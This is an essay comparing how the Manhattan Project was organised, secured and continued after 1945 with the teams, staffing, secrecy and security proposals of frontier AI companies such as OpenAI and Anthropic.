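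In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, took the bomb project as a model. They recommended starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved, and they found little benefit in running more than three or four. Lenfle argues that the economists missed the most interesting part of the project. Until mid-1944 it did resemble a race between designs, but this led to a dead end. Groves and Oppenheimer got out of it by reviving a method they had rejected, combining rival methods and moving people from one design to another.

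Combining methods isn't always possible. It worked for uranium enrichment because every plant produced the same substance at a different concentration, so one plant could use another's output. The work on the uranium and plutonium bombs couldn't be combined this way, and Groves had to pay for both to the end.

Ord calculates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, so with hindsight uranium looks like a very expensive backup. But *Critical Assembly* (1993), the technical history of Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson and colleagues, describes plutonium as the backup for uranium and, in a passage Lenfle quotes, calls the plutonium programme the most costly example of multiple approaches. Someone who had to choose one route in July 1944 would have had good reasons to drop either.

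Ord is impressed that the uranium and plutonium efforts, despite being so different, finished within three days of each other, and partly credits accurate timetabling. The dates of the bombings are weak evidence for that, because the plutonium design had already worked in the Trinity test three weeks before the first bombing.

The case for parallel work also depends on being in a hurry. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, wrote in 1959 that a project with plenty of time should do more background research before it starts development. Lenfle believes that the bomb's managers would have done this without the war, and that the bomb would then have taken years longer. He studied a single case, a famous success with almost unlimited money, so we can learn from it how parallel work succeeded there but not how often it is worthwhile. Other big weapons projects didn't necessarily work this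 way. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile programme, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process.

### Secrecy and the weekly meeting

Groves wanted workers to know only what they needed for their own tasks. This policy, called compartmentalisation, went back to Gregory Breit, who had coordinated the early research on bomb physics before Oppenheimer replaced him. Groves called it "the very heart of security", but he also liked it because it made people "stick to their knitting". He did not want scientists using the project to satisfy their curiosity.

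Many scientists hated compartmentalisation. Leo Szilard complained in 1942 that he and his old friend Edward Teller had orders to keep things from each other, and that this spoiled even the conversations they were allowed to have. Edward Condon, an industrial physicist whom Groves had brought in as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 and gave compartmentalisation as one of his reasons.

A few weeks later, Bethe proposed a regular meeting, the Colloquium, where scientists could hear what the rest of Los Alamos was doing. The laboratory's isolation made this easier to accept, since information could come in from the other sites but could not leave without Groves's permission. Groves was still disturbed to learn that Oppenheimer had reviewed the whole programme at the first meeting. They compromised by restricting what anyone could say about the other sites and by admitting only people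 who had a scientific degree and whose colleagues had vouched for them, which kept out most of the soldiers and technicians.

It is hard to tell how much the Colloquium helped the technical work. The physicist Victor Weisskopf thought that people had to know the whole problem to be creative. Hawkins and Groves both said that the Colloquium mattered less for information than for giving people a sense of common purpose. It didn't keep everyone informed. By January 1944, a committee that Oppenheimer's managers had set up to communicate with other sites had to work on communication between parts of Los Alamos itself.

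Neither policy kept out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had recruited in Britain, arrived with the British mission in August 1944 and later gave the Soviets very detailed documents on the implosion bomb. According to Ord, Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described the bomb to them in October 1944. But Ord's table dates the first Soviet news of implosion to March 1945. Some of his dates may be when a spy handed over information, and others when it reached Soviet scientists.

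Open discussion does not explain all the leaks. Both men were physicists, the kind of people the Colloquium was for, but David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also passed on details of the bomb, and George Koval spied at Oak Ridge, which made no such exception for open discussion.

The most valuable leak may have come before the Colloquium existed. Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet programme usually range from one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. The first scientists were only just moving to Los Alamos that month. Ord tentatively names the source as Fuchs, who was still in Britain.

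German and Japanese spies appear to have learned little about the project, although Ord warns that there isn't much evidence about their efforts. Soviet intelligence was more successful. It had a large network in place before the war and recruited people who sympathised with communism or thought they were helping an ally. Compartmentalisation could limit what each spy knew, but it was little use against someone like Fuchs, who needed detailed knowledge to do his job. Secrecy could also reveal that there was something to hide. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from the journals.

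### How much depended on Oppenheimer?

Many of the physicists credited Oppenheimer personally with the laboratory's success, and several called him charismatic. This interested Thorpe and Shapin because the sociologist Max Weber had associated charisma with a world that bureaucracy was replacing, and Los Alamos had plenty of bureaucracy.

Their explanation is that nobody could agree what kind of place the laboratory was. It had features of an Army base, a university and an engineering company, each with different rules about who could give orders or ask questions, so somebody had to say which rules applied. When the Army's security officer complained that a young soldier had sat on the edge of his desk, Oppenheimer told him that anybody in the laboratory could sit on anybody else's desk.

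On this account, Oppenheimer owed his charisma partly to his colleagues. He had wanted to wear a uniform, but Rabi, Bacher and others pushed him into defending the scientists against the Army. He also left most of the unpleasant jobs to other people. Parsons wanted a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" to enforce the schedule, and Allison ended up enforcing it. The scientists mostly blamed others for the pressure and credited Oppenheimer with the Colloquium, although Bethe had proposed it.

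The evidence for all this comes from people's recollections. Security rules prohibited personal journals, and Thorpe and Shapin found no record of anyone using the word "charisma" about Oppenheimer before the bomb succeeded. Some of the praise dates from around 1954, when the government withdrew his security clearance and his friends defended his character. Thorpe and Shapin still trust the general picture because so many people gave similar accounts. Most of those people were physicists, though, and not all physicists agreed. Seth Neddermeyer, sometimes called the father of implosion, thought Oppenheimer was an intellectual snob.

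Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, objects to treating Los Alamos as mainly a scientific success. He points out that the Army engineers and companies such as DuPont already knew how to run very large projects, and that the bomb depended on Oak Ridge and Hanford. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* goes further and calls Groves the one indispensable man, but this still gives too much credit to one person. The events of 1944 fit Hughes's view better. Oppenheimer's standing with the scientists must have made it easier to redirect the laboratory in two weeks, but it could not have produced a new enrichment plant. That required Groves, an engineering firm and a process that the Navy had already developed.

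Thorpe and Shapin suspect that this kind of authority is becoming more common in technology companies, where people are often unsure whether they are doing business or academic research. Writing in 2000, they gave Steve Jobs of Apple and Larry Ellison of Oracle as examples.

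## How are frontier AI teams organised, and do they resemble Los Alamos?

In July 2025, three weeks after leaving OpenAI, the software engineer Calvin French-Owen (2025) wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company "started like Los Alamos". In his account, it began as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the cutting edge of science, accidentally produced an enormously popular consumer app, ChatGPT, and later aimed to sell to businesses and governments as well.

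French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, so he didn't see its early years, and Los Alamos is an odd comparison for them. Los Alamos had to deliver a bomb from the day it opened, whereas OpenAI's first researchers worked on robot hands and video games as well as language models because they didn't know what would turn out to matter. French-Owen is a better source on the company during his time there, though he saw it mainly from one product team.

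### Who does what

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report ends by crediting contributors under headings including pretraining, vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. One of the jobs listed is "training run babysitting". Reports on newer and smaller models credit people with much the same work, though each organisation sorts it differently.

Data work takes a lot of people, who collect text, filter it and produce new material for the model to learn from. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 20 people with data engineering on a Korean model, slightly more than the 18 in model engineering. For a family of open-source models, *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 people for pretraining data, 17 for mid-training data (a stage in between, which usually uses smaller and more selective data) and 30 for post-training data. Seven people appear in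 all three groups, so these are not fully separate teams.

The people in pretraining design the model and run the largest training jobs. French-Owen describes their work as ranging from experimentation to engineering. Most ideas start as small experiments, which might change the algorithm or just the mixture of data. The promising ones go into a bigger run. The biggest runs mostly involve getting a huge number of computers to work together and fixing whatever goes wrong. He says the best research managers can connect many separate experiments and bring them together in one large model.

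Post-training teams set the model problems, decide how to score its answers and collect human judgements of its behaviour. Infrastructure teams keep the chips running, and a model report may name very few of their members. The A.X K2 report lists two people under computing infrastructure, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) lists three for the systems that run the finished model. These small numbers can understate the work involved. French-Owen writes that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible next to the cost of the chips, and that the company ran everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so much of the labour was done by people OpenAI didn't employ.

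Evaluation teams find out what a model can do, and safety teams try to stop it doing harm. Lialikova and colleagues list eight people for evaluation and analysis, as many as for the model's architecture. At Los Alamos, Hans Bethe's division tried to calculate how a bomb would behave before anyone built it. AI companies have to do more of this work after building a model, because scaling laws don't predict its skills. French-Owen saw many people working on safety at OpenAI, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on the possibility of an AI seeking power, and the company published little of the work.

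Product teams turn the model into something people can use. French-Owen's main example is Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025. About eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing and a product manager built it in seven weeks. He thinks it would have failed without those particular people. But they built it around a model that far more people had made, and he adds in a footnote that they relied on OpenAI's reinforcement learning, human data and infrastructure teams.

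### Counting names and counting staff

The number of names on AI papers has grown enormously since 2017, although not steadily.

| Paper or report | Year | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 |
| GPT-4o system card | 2024 | 417 |
| o1 system card | 2024 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 43 |

A system card is a company's account of a model's abilities and risks. The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) come from an Ars Technica article, *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*. The initials of the Gemini report's first 43 authors spell out a sentence about the model, so the order of those names doesn't show who did the most.

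The number of names on an author list is an unreliable measure of a team's size. OpenAI grew during 2024, yet o1's system card has far fewer names than GPT-4o's, which came out a few months earlier. The article suggests that Google's criteria for authorship are very inclusive, but Google doesn't apply the same criteria to all its reports. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributors to one of Google's open models alphabetically, with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, between Jitendra Harlalka and Anja Hauth. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) separates 20 core contributors, eight of whom led particular parts of the work, from four overall leads and ten "sponsors", including Hassabis. Someone counting names would give him the same weight in both reports as a person who had spent months on the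 code.

Staff numbers are a better guide to the size of the companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| 2024 | just over 1,000 (May) | about 940 (end of year) |
| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | |
| 2026 | about 4,500 (March) | 5,300 (September) |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and the next two, for OpenAI, come from French-Owen. Tetley (2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic's more recent numbers come from its stock market filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Google and Meta are harder to compare because their AI researchers work inside much larger companies.

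Los Alamos had just over 2,200 workers in May 1945, so both companies are now at least twice its size. The gap is smaller for technical staff. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an internal study which found that technical employees had fallen from 61 to 56 per cent of Anthropic's workforce over a year, because sales, finance and recruitment were growing faster. If the share was still 56 per cent in September, Anthropic had about 3,000 technical staff. These figures exclude AI agents, which now do some of the research.

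In 2015 Altman wanted the "top ~50" researchers, and AI companies still talk this way. Anthropic says in its filing that the density of talent matters more than the number of people, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* on the French site Developpez. By then its staff had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. Oppenheimer had also found that he needed many more than the six scientists he first planned for.

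### Customers, goals and rivals

The Army was Los Alamos's only customer and also funded it, so the laboratory didn't have to win sales. French-Owen was surprised by how much OpenAI focused on consumers. Staff measured everything in paying subscribers, and much of the company's code was designed for people using its models through chat. A mass market gives a company money and constant information about what works, but it also takes people away from research, which helps explain Anthropic's changing mix of staff.

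The goal is also less clear. Martin and Halina argue that AI lacks the clear target the bomb-makers had, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes much the same point in *AI researchers' challenges*, an Interconnects newsletter article written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023. French-Owen's account of OpenAI offers some support. When he first asked about the research plans for the next quarter, he was told there weren't any, though a plan existed by the time he left. Researchers mostly chose their own problems and tended to ignore anything they found boring.

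But a company with an open-ended goal can still set narrow ones. In November 2024 OpenAI decided to launch a coding agent during the following year, and it did. Unlike Los Alamos, though, a company has no obvious way to tell when a line of research has failed for good. Oppenheimer learned from a measurement of plutonium that the plutonium gun wouldn't work. If a model does badly at something, more data, a different training method or more computing power might still fix it.

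OpenAI also tries things in parallel less deliberately than Groves did. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company committed to a launch, because small groups had started them without asking permission. It then merged two teams in what French-Owen calls a slightly chaotic way. When the team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, it asked their managers and had two the next day. That flexibility is the feature in his account that most resembles Los Alamos, which reorganised around implosion in 1944. It also leads to duplication, and he came across about half a dozen code libraries for the same kinds of task.

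Groves could take a process from the Navy and feed its output into plants that other companies ran, but no one has similar authority over the AI industry. No one could order OpenAI to hand a half-trained model to Anthropic, even if the combination would be better than either company's own model. French-Owen described the field in 2025 as a three-horse race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all watching one another closely. The competing companies can try more approaches than one laboratory would, but they also repeat one another's failures without knowing it.

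### Staff who can leave

People do move between the companies all the time. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper, had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic by the following year. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper eventually left Google, though Noam Shazeer returned in 2024. French-Owen says many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and by the time he left, Meta was hiring from OpenAI. Developpez reports that Altman claimed Meta had offered some of his best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and that OpenAI later offered retention bonuses of $1.5 million.

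Physicists could leave Los Alamos, as Edward Condon did within weeks of its opening, but there was no rival American bomb laboratory for them to join. The Soviet Union had to rely on spies such as Klaus Fuchs for the kind of knowledge that an AI company can try to gain by hiring a rival's researchers. Those researchers are supposed to leave files and trade secrets behind, but they keep what they have learned about which ideas are worth trying.

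The best-known departures make moves seem more common than they are. After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen was in the longest-serving 30 per cent of staff. If the company then had about 3,000 people, roughly 900 of the thousand or so who were there when he arrived had stayed. These numbers are rounded, but they suggest that only about a tenth of the original group had left. Of the 43 people named on the A.X K2 report, five are marked as having changed affiliation since doing the work.

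Anthropic appears to lose few people as well. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that its staff have been there for a median of about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring could explain this short median without high turnover. Even if nobody had left since the end of 2024, more than 80 per cent of the people there in September 2026 would have joined within the previous 21 months. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report drawing on CNN, quotes the head of a firm that tracks private shareholdings as saying that very few employees leave Anthropic, because they know what it would cost them.

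The cost would be considerable. That firm estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing, and about 600 held more than $100 million. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts shares at nearly two-thirds of the company's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026. The value of those shares depends on the company's success, which gives staff a financial reason to stay.

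Owning shares also gives staff a reason to want the work to continue, and Anthropic seems to worry about this. Developpez reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy. Lambert sees a broader change in motives since the war. Many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are trying to succeed at something they think might hurt them.

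### Secrecy without a fence

Google published the Transformer in full in 2017, and the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described its training data. But in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever had already written to Musk and others in January 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI.

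French-Owen found a milder form of compartmentalisation inside OpenAI. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and different staff had access to different areas of Slack, the messaging service the company ran on. The company guarded its revenue and spending even more closely. Groves would have found these restrictions familiar, but not the single code repository that engineers from different teams shared. He also wouldn't have tolerated the leaks to the press, where French-Owen regularly read news before OpenAI had announced it to its own employees.

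Lambert worries about how closed research affects everyone else. He argues that researchers have traditionally judged an idea by whether other groups could use it or arrived at something similar. With fewer companies publishing, such checks are harder to make, and a vague sentence in one company's paper might lead others to waste a lot of money. He had heard that Google was absorbing Transformer-related projects into Gemini, which left a gap in public research, where its researchers used to test ideas with academics. Two errors support his concern, the graphite error that German scientists never caught and the scaling-law error that another group soon caught.

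He blames comparisons with the Manhattan Project for making a tense period more confusing, and says in his subtitle that AI needs to heal its research norms, not "build a super project". He thinks competitive pressure makes companies secretive once a technology becomes feasible, and doesn't claim that the comparisons caused this secrecy. He also finds faults in the research culture that secrecy can't explain, such as conferences overwhelmed with papers and social media that reward exaggerated claims.

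Commercial secrets also seem to leak fairly easily. Lambert reports an estimate that most techniques took between zero and 18 months to get from closed companies to open-source developers or academics. Publication continues too. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private but releases those of Gemma, and K2-Horizon's developers describe their models as open source. Outsiders can still learn a great deal about how to train a good model, but less about what makes the best models better.

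### What wartime security would cost

Some people want much tighter security, at least for the most capable models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) considers what an actual Manhattan Project for AI would need. It uses a scale by RAND researchers that runs from SL1, which protects against amateur hackers, to SL5, which is meant to withstand intelligence agencies. These agencies can assign more than a thousand people to a theft and combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware.

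The weights would be kept in guarded, windowless buildings with no connection to outside networks, and staff would leave their phones at the door. Investigators would check the hardware for hidden flaws. New employees might wait months or years for a background check and would then work under constant monitoring. The article also describes a rule the National Security Agency adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks, which requires two people to approve any risky action involving sensitive data.

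Recruitment would suffer first. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass security checks. Others would refuse to live on a remote site. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, says that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

The wartime project had a similar problem and solved it partly by relaxing its own rules. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, shortly before his reactor first worked. In July 1943 Groves ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer regardless of what was in his file, because Groves considered him essential. This approach gave the United States its best scientists, but it also let in Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy whom the British had cleared. A government that wanted to recruit the best AI researchers quickly would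 also have to choose between keeping its security rules and relaxing them to get the people it wanted, and it would have less chance of convincing those people that the work was a wartime emergency.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks SL5 would be less of a burden than it looks. He says most work at an AI company doesn't require permission to read the weights of its best model, so SL5 would affect only small groups. He also recommends it only for projects important enough that they must keep out the most capable states.

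This works well for weights, which are files, but it protects ideas much less. Someone who knows how a company trained its reasoning model can explain it to a rival without copying anything, and the people with useful ideas are spread across data, pretraining and post-training. Protecting what they know would mean screening and watching thousands of people, which is where the heavy recruitment costs come from. A company or government would have to decide which theft it feared more, since stolen weights give a rival one working model immediately, while stolen methods might help with every later model.

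Tighter rules would also slow the work. OpenAI could not have lent two engineers to Codex overnight if each had needed a new clearance, and an isolated site would rule out the rented cloud computing the company depended on. Groves accepted such drawbacks in most of the project, though the Colloquium was a partial exception.

Selling access to a model creates a security risk that Groves never faced. According to Nevo, nobody knows how to reliably prevent users of an internet-connected model from extracting sensitive information, possibly including its weights. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model to imitate another model's answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with o1. An AI company could avoid these risks by keeping its best model off the market, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

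### Does a small team have better ideas?

Altman's belief in a few exceptional people has some support in research on science as a whole. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, using later citations to judge whether each had opened a new direction or extended an old one.

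Take a paper and count three groups of later papers. The first group, A, cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, as if it had replaced them. The second, B, cite both the paper and some of those works, and the third, C, cite only the older works. The disruption score is

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The score runs from 1, when a paper has completely replaced its predecessors, to −1, when everyone treats the paper as an addition to them. A paper with 60 later papers in group A and 20 in each of the other groups would score 0.4.

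Scores fell steadily as teams grew in all three kinds of work. Work by the same scientists also scored lower when they were in larger teams, so the pattern wasn't just a result of more original people preferring to work alone. Small teams drew more on older and less popular ideas, while large teams tended to build on recent successes. Wu and his colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams.

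In *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025), Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli challenged the measurement. Reference lists have become longer. The longer a paper's list, the more likely it is that later papers will cite something on it, which moves them into group B or C and lowers the paper's score even if it is just as original. After adjusting for this and other changes in citation habits, they found that the effect of team size was very small, and that among teams of more than about eight authors, larger ones scored slightly higher.

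Even the original result would not show that making a team smaller makes it more inventive. People form teams to suit the work, and a project that needs a huge computer and hundreds of engineers is often one whose basic idea is already known. The early history of the bomb fits that explanation. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, and an industry then had to produce it. The history of language models looks similar, since eight people wrote the Transformer paper and much larger teams built later models. But a small team can also do follow-on work. The 43 people credited on A.X K2 built a language model years after others had shown how.

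The study is weakest as a guide to what AI companies are doing now. Its data end in 2014, before the Transformer existed, and its score depends on published work that later researchers can cite. If four people at an AI company have an important idea and the company keeps it secret, there is no paper to score, and the idea may first appear publicly in a model whose report lists hundreds of names.

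## Who engineered the weapons that came after the first bombs?

Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in October 1945, two months after Japan surrendered, and many senior scientists went back to their universities. According to the popular story about the bomb, these departures should have done little harm, because the scientists had made their breakthrough and engineers could do the rest. Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval reserve officer who had helped assemble the Trinity device, replaced Oppenheimer as director. He agreed to serve for six months but stayed for 25 years.

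### What the scientists left behind

By the summer of 1947 the laboratory had about 1,200 employees, a little over half as many as in May 1945, and some 300 more at an outpost near Albuquerque. According to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, a small group of very talented scientists had built a few bombs, largely by trial and error, and most of them had gone. They left behind a few assistants, some experienced technicians and thousands of detailed reports, but no production lines or printed operating manuals.

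Only a few people had seen any given process during the war, and the project had made too few bombs for anyone to be sure of repeating it. The staff didn't know whether explosive parts made in California would behave like those made at Los Alamos, or whether parts from 1945 would still work in 1948. Some wondered whether the wartime parts had been reliable at all or the scientists had just been lucky. The plutonium bomb had worked all four times it was fired, including two tests at Bikini in 1946, but that was a small sample for judging a weapon the country meant to depend on.

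The factories were also in trouble. Radiation had made the graphite in Hanford's reactors swell, so the Army had shut down the oldest reactor to save it and was running the other two at reduced power. The chemical plants there recovered plutonium but sent the leftover uranium into waste tanks, even though the Commission was very short of ore. In March 1947 the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, told his scientific advisers that weapon production was in a real emergency.

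Some of the wartime leaders still helped. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, and a meeting with him in April 1947 greatly improved morale at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe visited in the summer to discuss new designs. But they were visitors, and Bradbury gave the daily work to a fairly junior team.

### The telephone company takes over at Sandia

Bradbury wanted Los Alamos to do research and leave production to others, and he already had somewhere to send that work. In 1945 Oppenheimer had set up an ordnance engineering branch near Albuquerque, called Z Division after its first head, Jerrold Zacharias, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs, Bell System Mark 25th Anniversary* (1974). *Sandia National Laboratories* (Furman, 1988) describes its site in February 1946 as a maze of abandoned hangars and warehouses in the middle of a graveyard for obsolete aeroplanes.

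Z Division had to turn laboratory devices into weapons soldiers could maintain. Its engineers built full-size mock-ups to determine the exact size and position of each part so they could write specifications for manufacturers. They tested parts in every way they could think of, wrote manuals and trained Army officers to assemble bombs. Hewlett and Duncan call this creating a new technology, complete with technicians, tools and textbooks. The division had too few people and too little housing, and it quarrelled with the Army officers who ran the base.

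The University of California, which held the contract for Los Alamos, had never wanted this part of the job. Its business manager complained in 1947 that he had agreed to run Los Alamos and nothing else. According to New Mexico History's *Establishment of Sandia National Laboratory, 1945*, Z Division became a separate branch, Sandia Laboratory, on 1 April 1948. That December, the university told the Commission that it wanted to leave within six months.

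Wilson looked for an industrial company to replace it. He asked Mervin Kelly, the executive vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to inspect Los Alamos and Sandia. Kelly reported in May 1949 that Los Alamos was the best government laboratory in the country. At Sandia he found eager young men whose work was often amateurish, and he thought a good company could bring the laboratory up to standard in a year.

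Kelly avoided discussing which company should run Sandia, but the Commission wanted his, AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Laboratories. AT&T was reluctant because the government was suing it under the antitrust laws. The Attorney General offered reassurances, and President Truman personally asked the company to take the job. Its president accepted on 1 July 1949, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). AT&T gave the job to Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, because Sandia was an engineering laboratory. The Commission said it wanted the company because of Sandia's role in "bridging the gap between research and manufacturing operations", as quoted in Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History November 1ST 1949*. Western Electric already did that for the telephone system.

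Sandia Corporation, a new subsidiary of a telephone company, took over on 1 November 1949, and about 1,700 university employees moved to its payroll. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) describes the arrangement as "no-profit, no-fee". Within about four years of Hiroshima, one organisation was designing the nuclear part of the bomb and Sandia was engineering most of the rest.

### From hand-made bombs to the Mark 4

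In November 1947 Bradbury wrote that the bombs in the stockpile were still closer to laboratory devices than to production models. Assembling and testing them relied more on scientists with instruments than on technicians following checklists. The Mark 4, a successor to the plutonium bomb, was designed to be made in factories, with standard parts that less specialised crews could put together.

Los Alamos was also working on the nuclear core, which Sandia's engineers couldn't improve through their work on the rest of the bomb. Bethe and Marshall Holloway, a physicist who had worked at the laboratory during the war, expected the new designs to give a much larger explosion. A design that used scarce fissile material more efficiently could add to the stockpile without another plutonium production site like Hanford.

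The Commission tested the designs at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific, in April and May 1948. The operation, called Sandstone, took nearly 10,000 people to carry out three explosions. Aircraft relayed samples of the radioactive cloud to Los Alamos in less than 30 hours, because some of the substances the chemists wanted to measure decayed quickly. The first explosion was equivalent to 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 tons for the Nagasaki bomb.

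In May, before the third test, Bradbury ordered production to switch to the Mark 4, even if that left older bombs unfinished. He also stopped production of the old cores so that all the fissile material would go into new ones. By January 1949 the Commission expected to build more weapons than the military had requested in its late-1947 schedule.

The tests also showed how few people could do this work. The Soviet Union was putting pressure on Berlin that spring. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, warned against sending all the bomb assembly teams to Eniwetok, because an attack on the ships there could leave the United States with bombs and nobody to assemble them. Kenneth Nichols, the general in charge of the military side of the work, suggested recalling civilians who had served on the wartime assembly teams.

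The Mark 4 fits the popular story quite well. The wartime scientists had shown that the basic design worked, and mostly younger people then made it reliable and easier to produce. But some of the improvement came from physics, and Bethe, who had led the wartime calculations, was still advising.

### Counting the stockpile

The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The last column below is the total explosive power divided by the number of weapons.

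| Year | Weapons | Built that year | Retired that year | Total power (megatons) | Average per weapon (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9.53 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 | 35.25 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 241 | 49.95 | 59 |
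| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 17 | 72.80 | 62 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 535 | 1 | 339.01 | 199 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 806 | 87 | 2,879.99 | 1,189 |

Older books often give higher numbers for the stockpile. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 32 weapons for 1947 and 110 for 1948, more than twice the official figures. The official series is better because the government compiled it from its own records, though the department warned that it might revise the numbers. Even the low official totals for the first years overstate how many weapons were ready to use, since most were sets of parts. By one estimate, there were parts for about seven bombs in early 1947, none fully assembled.

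The number of weapons grew 23-fold between 1947 and 1950, only partly because of the Mark 4. The Commission also restarted the idle reactor at Hanford in 1948, began building two more and improved its supply of ore. The official figures don't break the total down by model, so retirements are a better sign of how fast the designs were changing. The United States retired 521 weapons from 1950 to 1952, more than it had built by the end of 1950, although that figure includes weapons it converted or modified.

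In 1955 the number of weapons rose by 42 per cent, but their total power rose more than eightfold because hydrogen bombs were entering the stockpile. Improving the Mark 4 could not have produced that increase in power.

### A successor that needed a new idea

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. Fusion needs extremely high temperatures, and a fission bomb is the obvious way to produce them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Infamous Teller-Ulam Report (1951)*, traces this idea to Enrico Fermi, who suggested it to Edward Teller as early as 1941. Teller spent much of the next ten years trying to make it work.

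Edward Teller's early concept for a hydrogen bomb was known as the Super. Participants at a Los Alamos conference in April 1946 concluded from very rough calculations that it would probably work. The first problem run on ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, was a simplified calculation for the Super. The machine's memory was far too small for the full problem, and the physicists learned little from the results.

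After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Truman decided, against the advice of his main scientific advisers, that work on the hydrogen bomb should continue. This gave Los Alamos a reason to study the Super closely. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition problem by hand and found that the Super would need much more tritium than Teller had assumed. Tritium is a rare form of hydrogen, and making it took up reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium. A calculation on ENIAC then convinced most of the people who studied it, but not Teller, that there was no practical way to ignite the Super.

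Truman had ordered a crash effort on the Super, a weapon that nobody knew how to make. More money or better engineers could greatly improve the Mark 4, but they could not have made the Super work.

The new idea came early in 1951, when Ulam was thinking about how to improve fission bombs and saw that the same approach might help with fusion. He took it to Teller, who developed it further, and they wrote a joint report in March. The physicist Kenneth Ford, who was working on the project, says in his memoir *Building the H Bomb* that the idea was special but not the only one around. He and his colleagues started calculating its consequences without dropping the others. It looked better the more they calculated, and within three months the General Advisory Committee had endorsed it as the route to follow.

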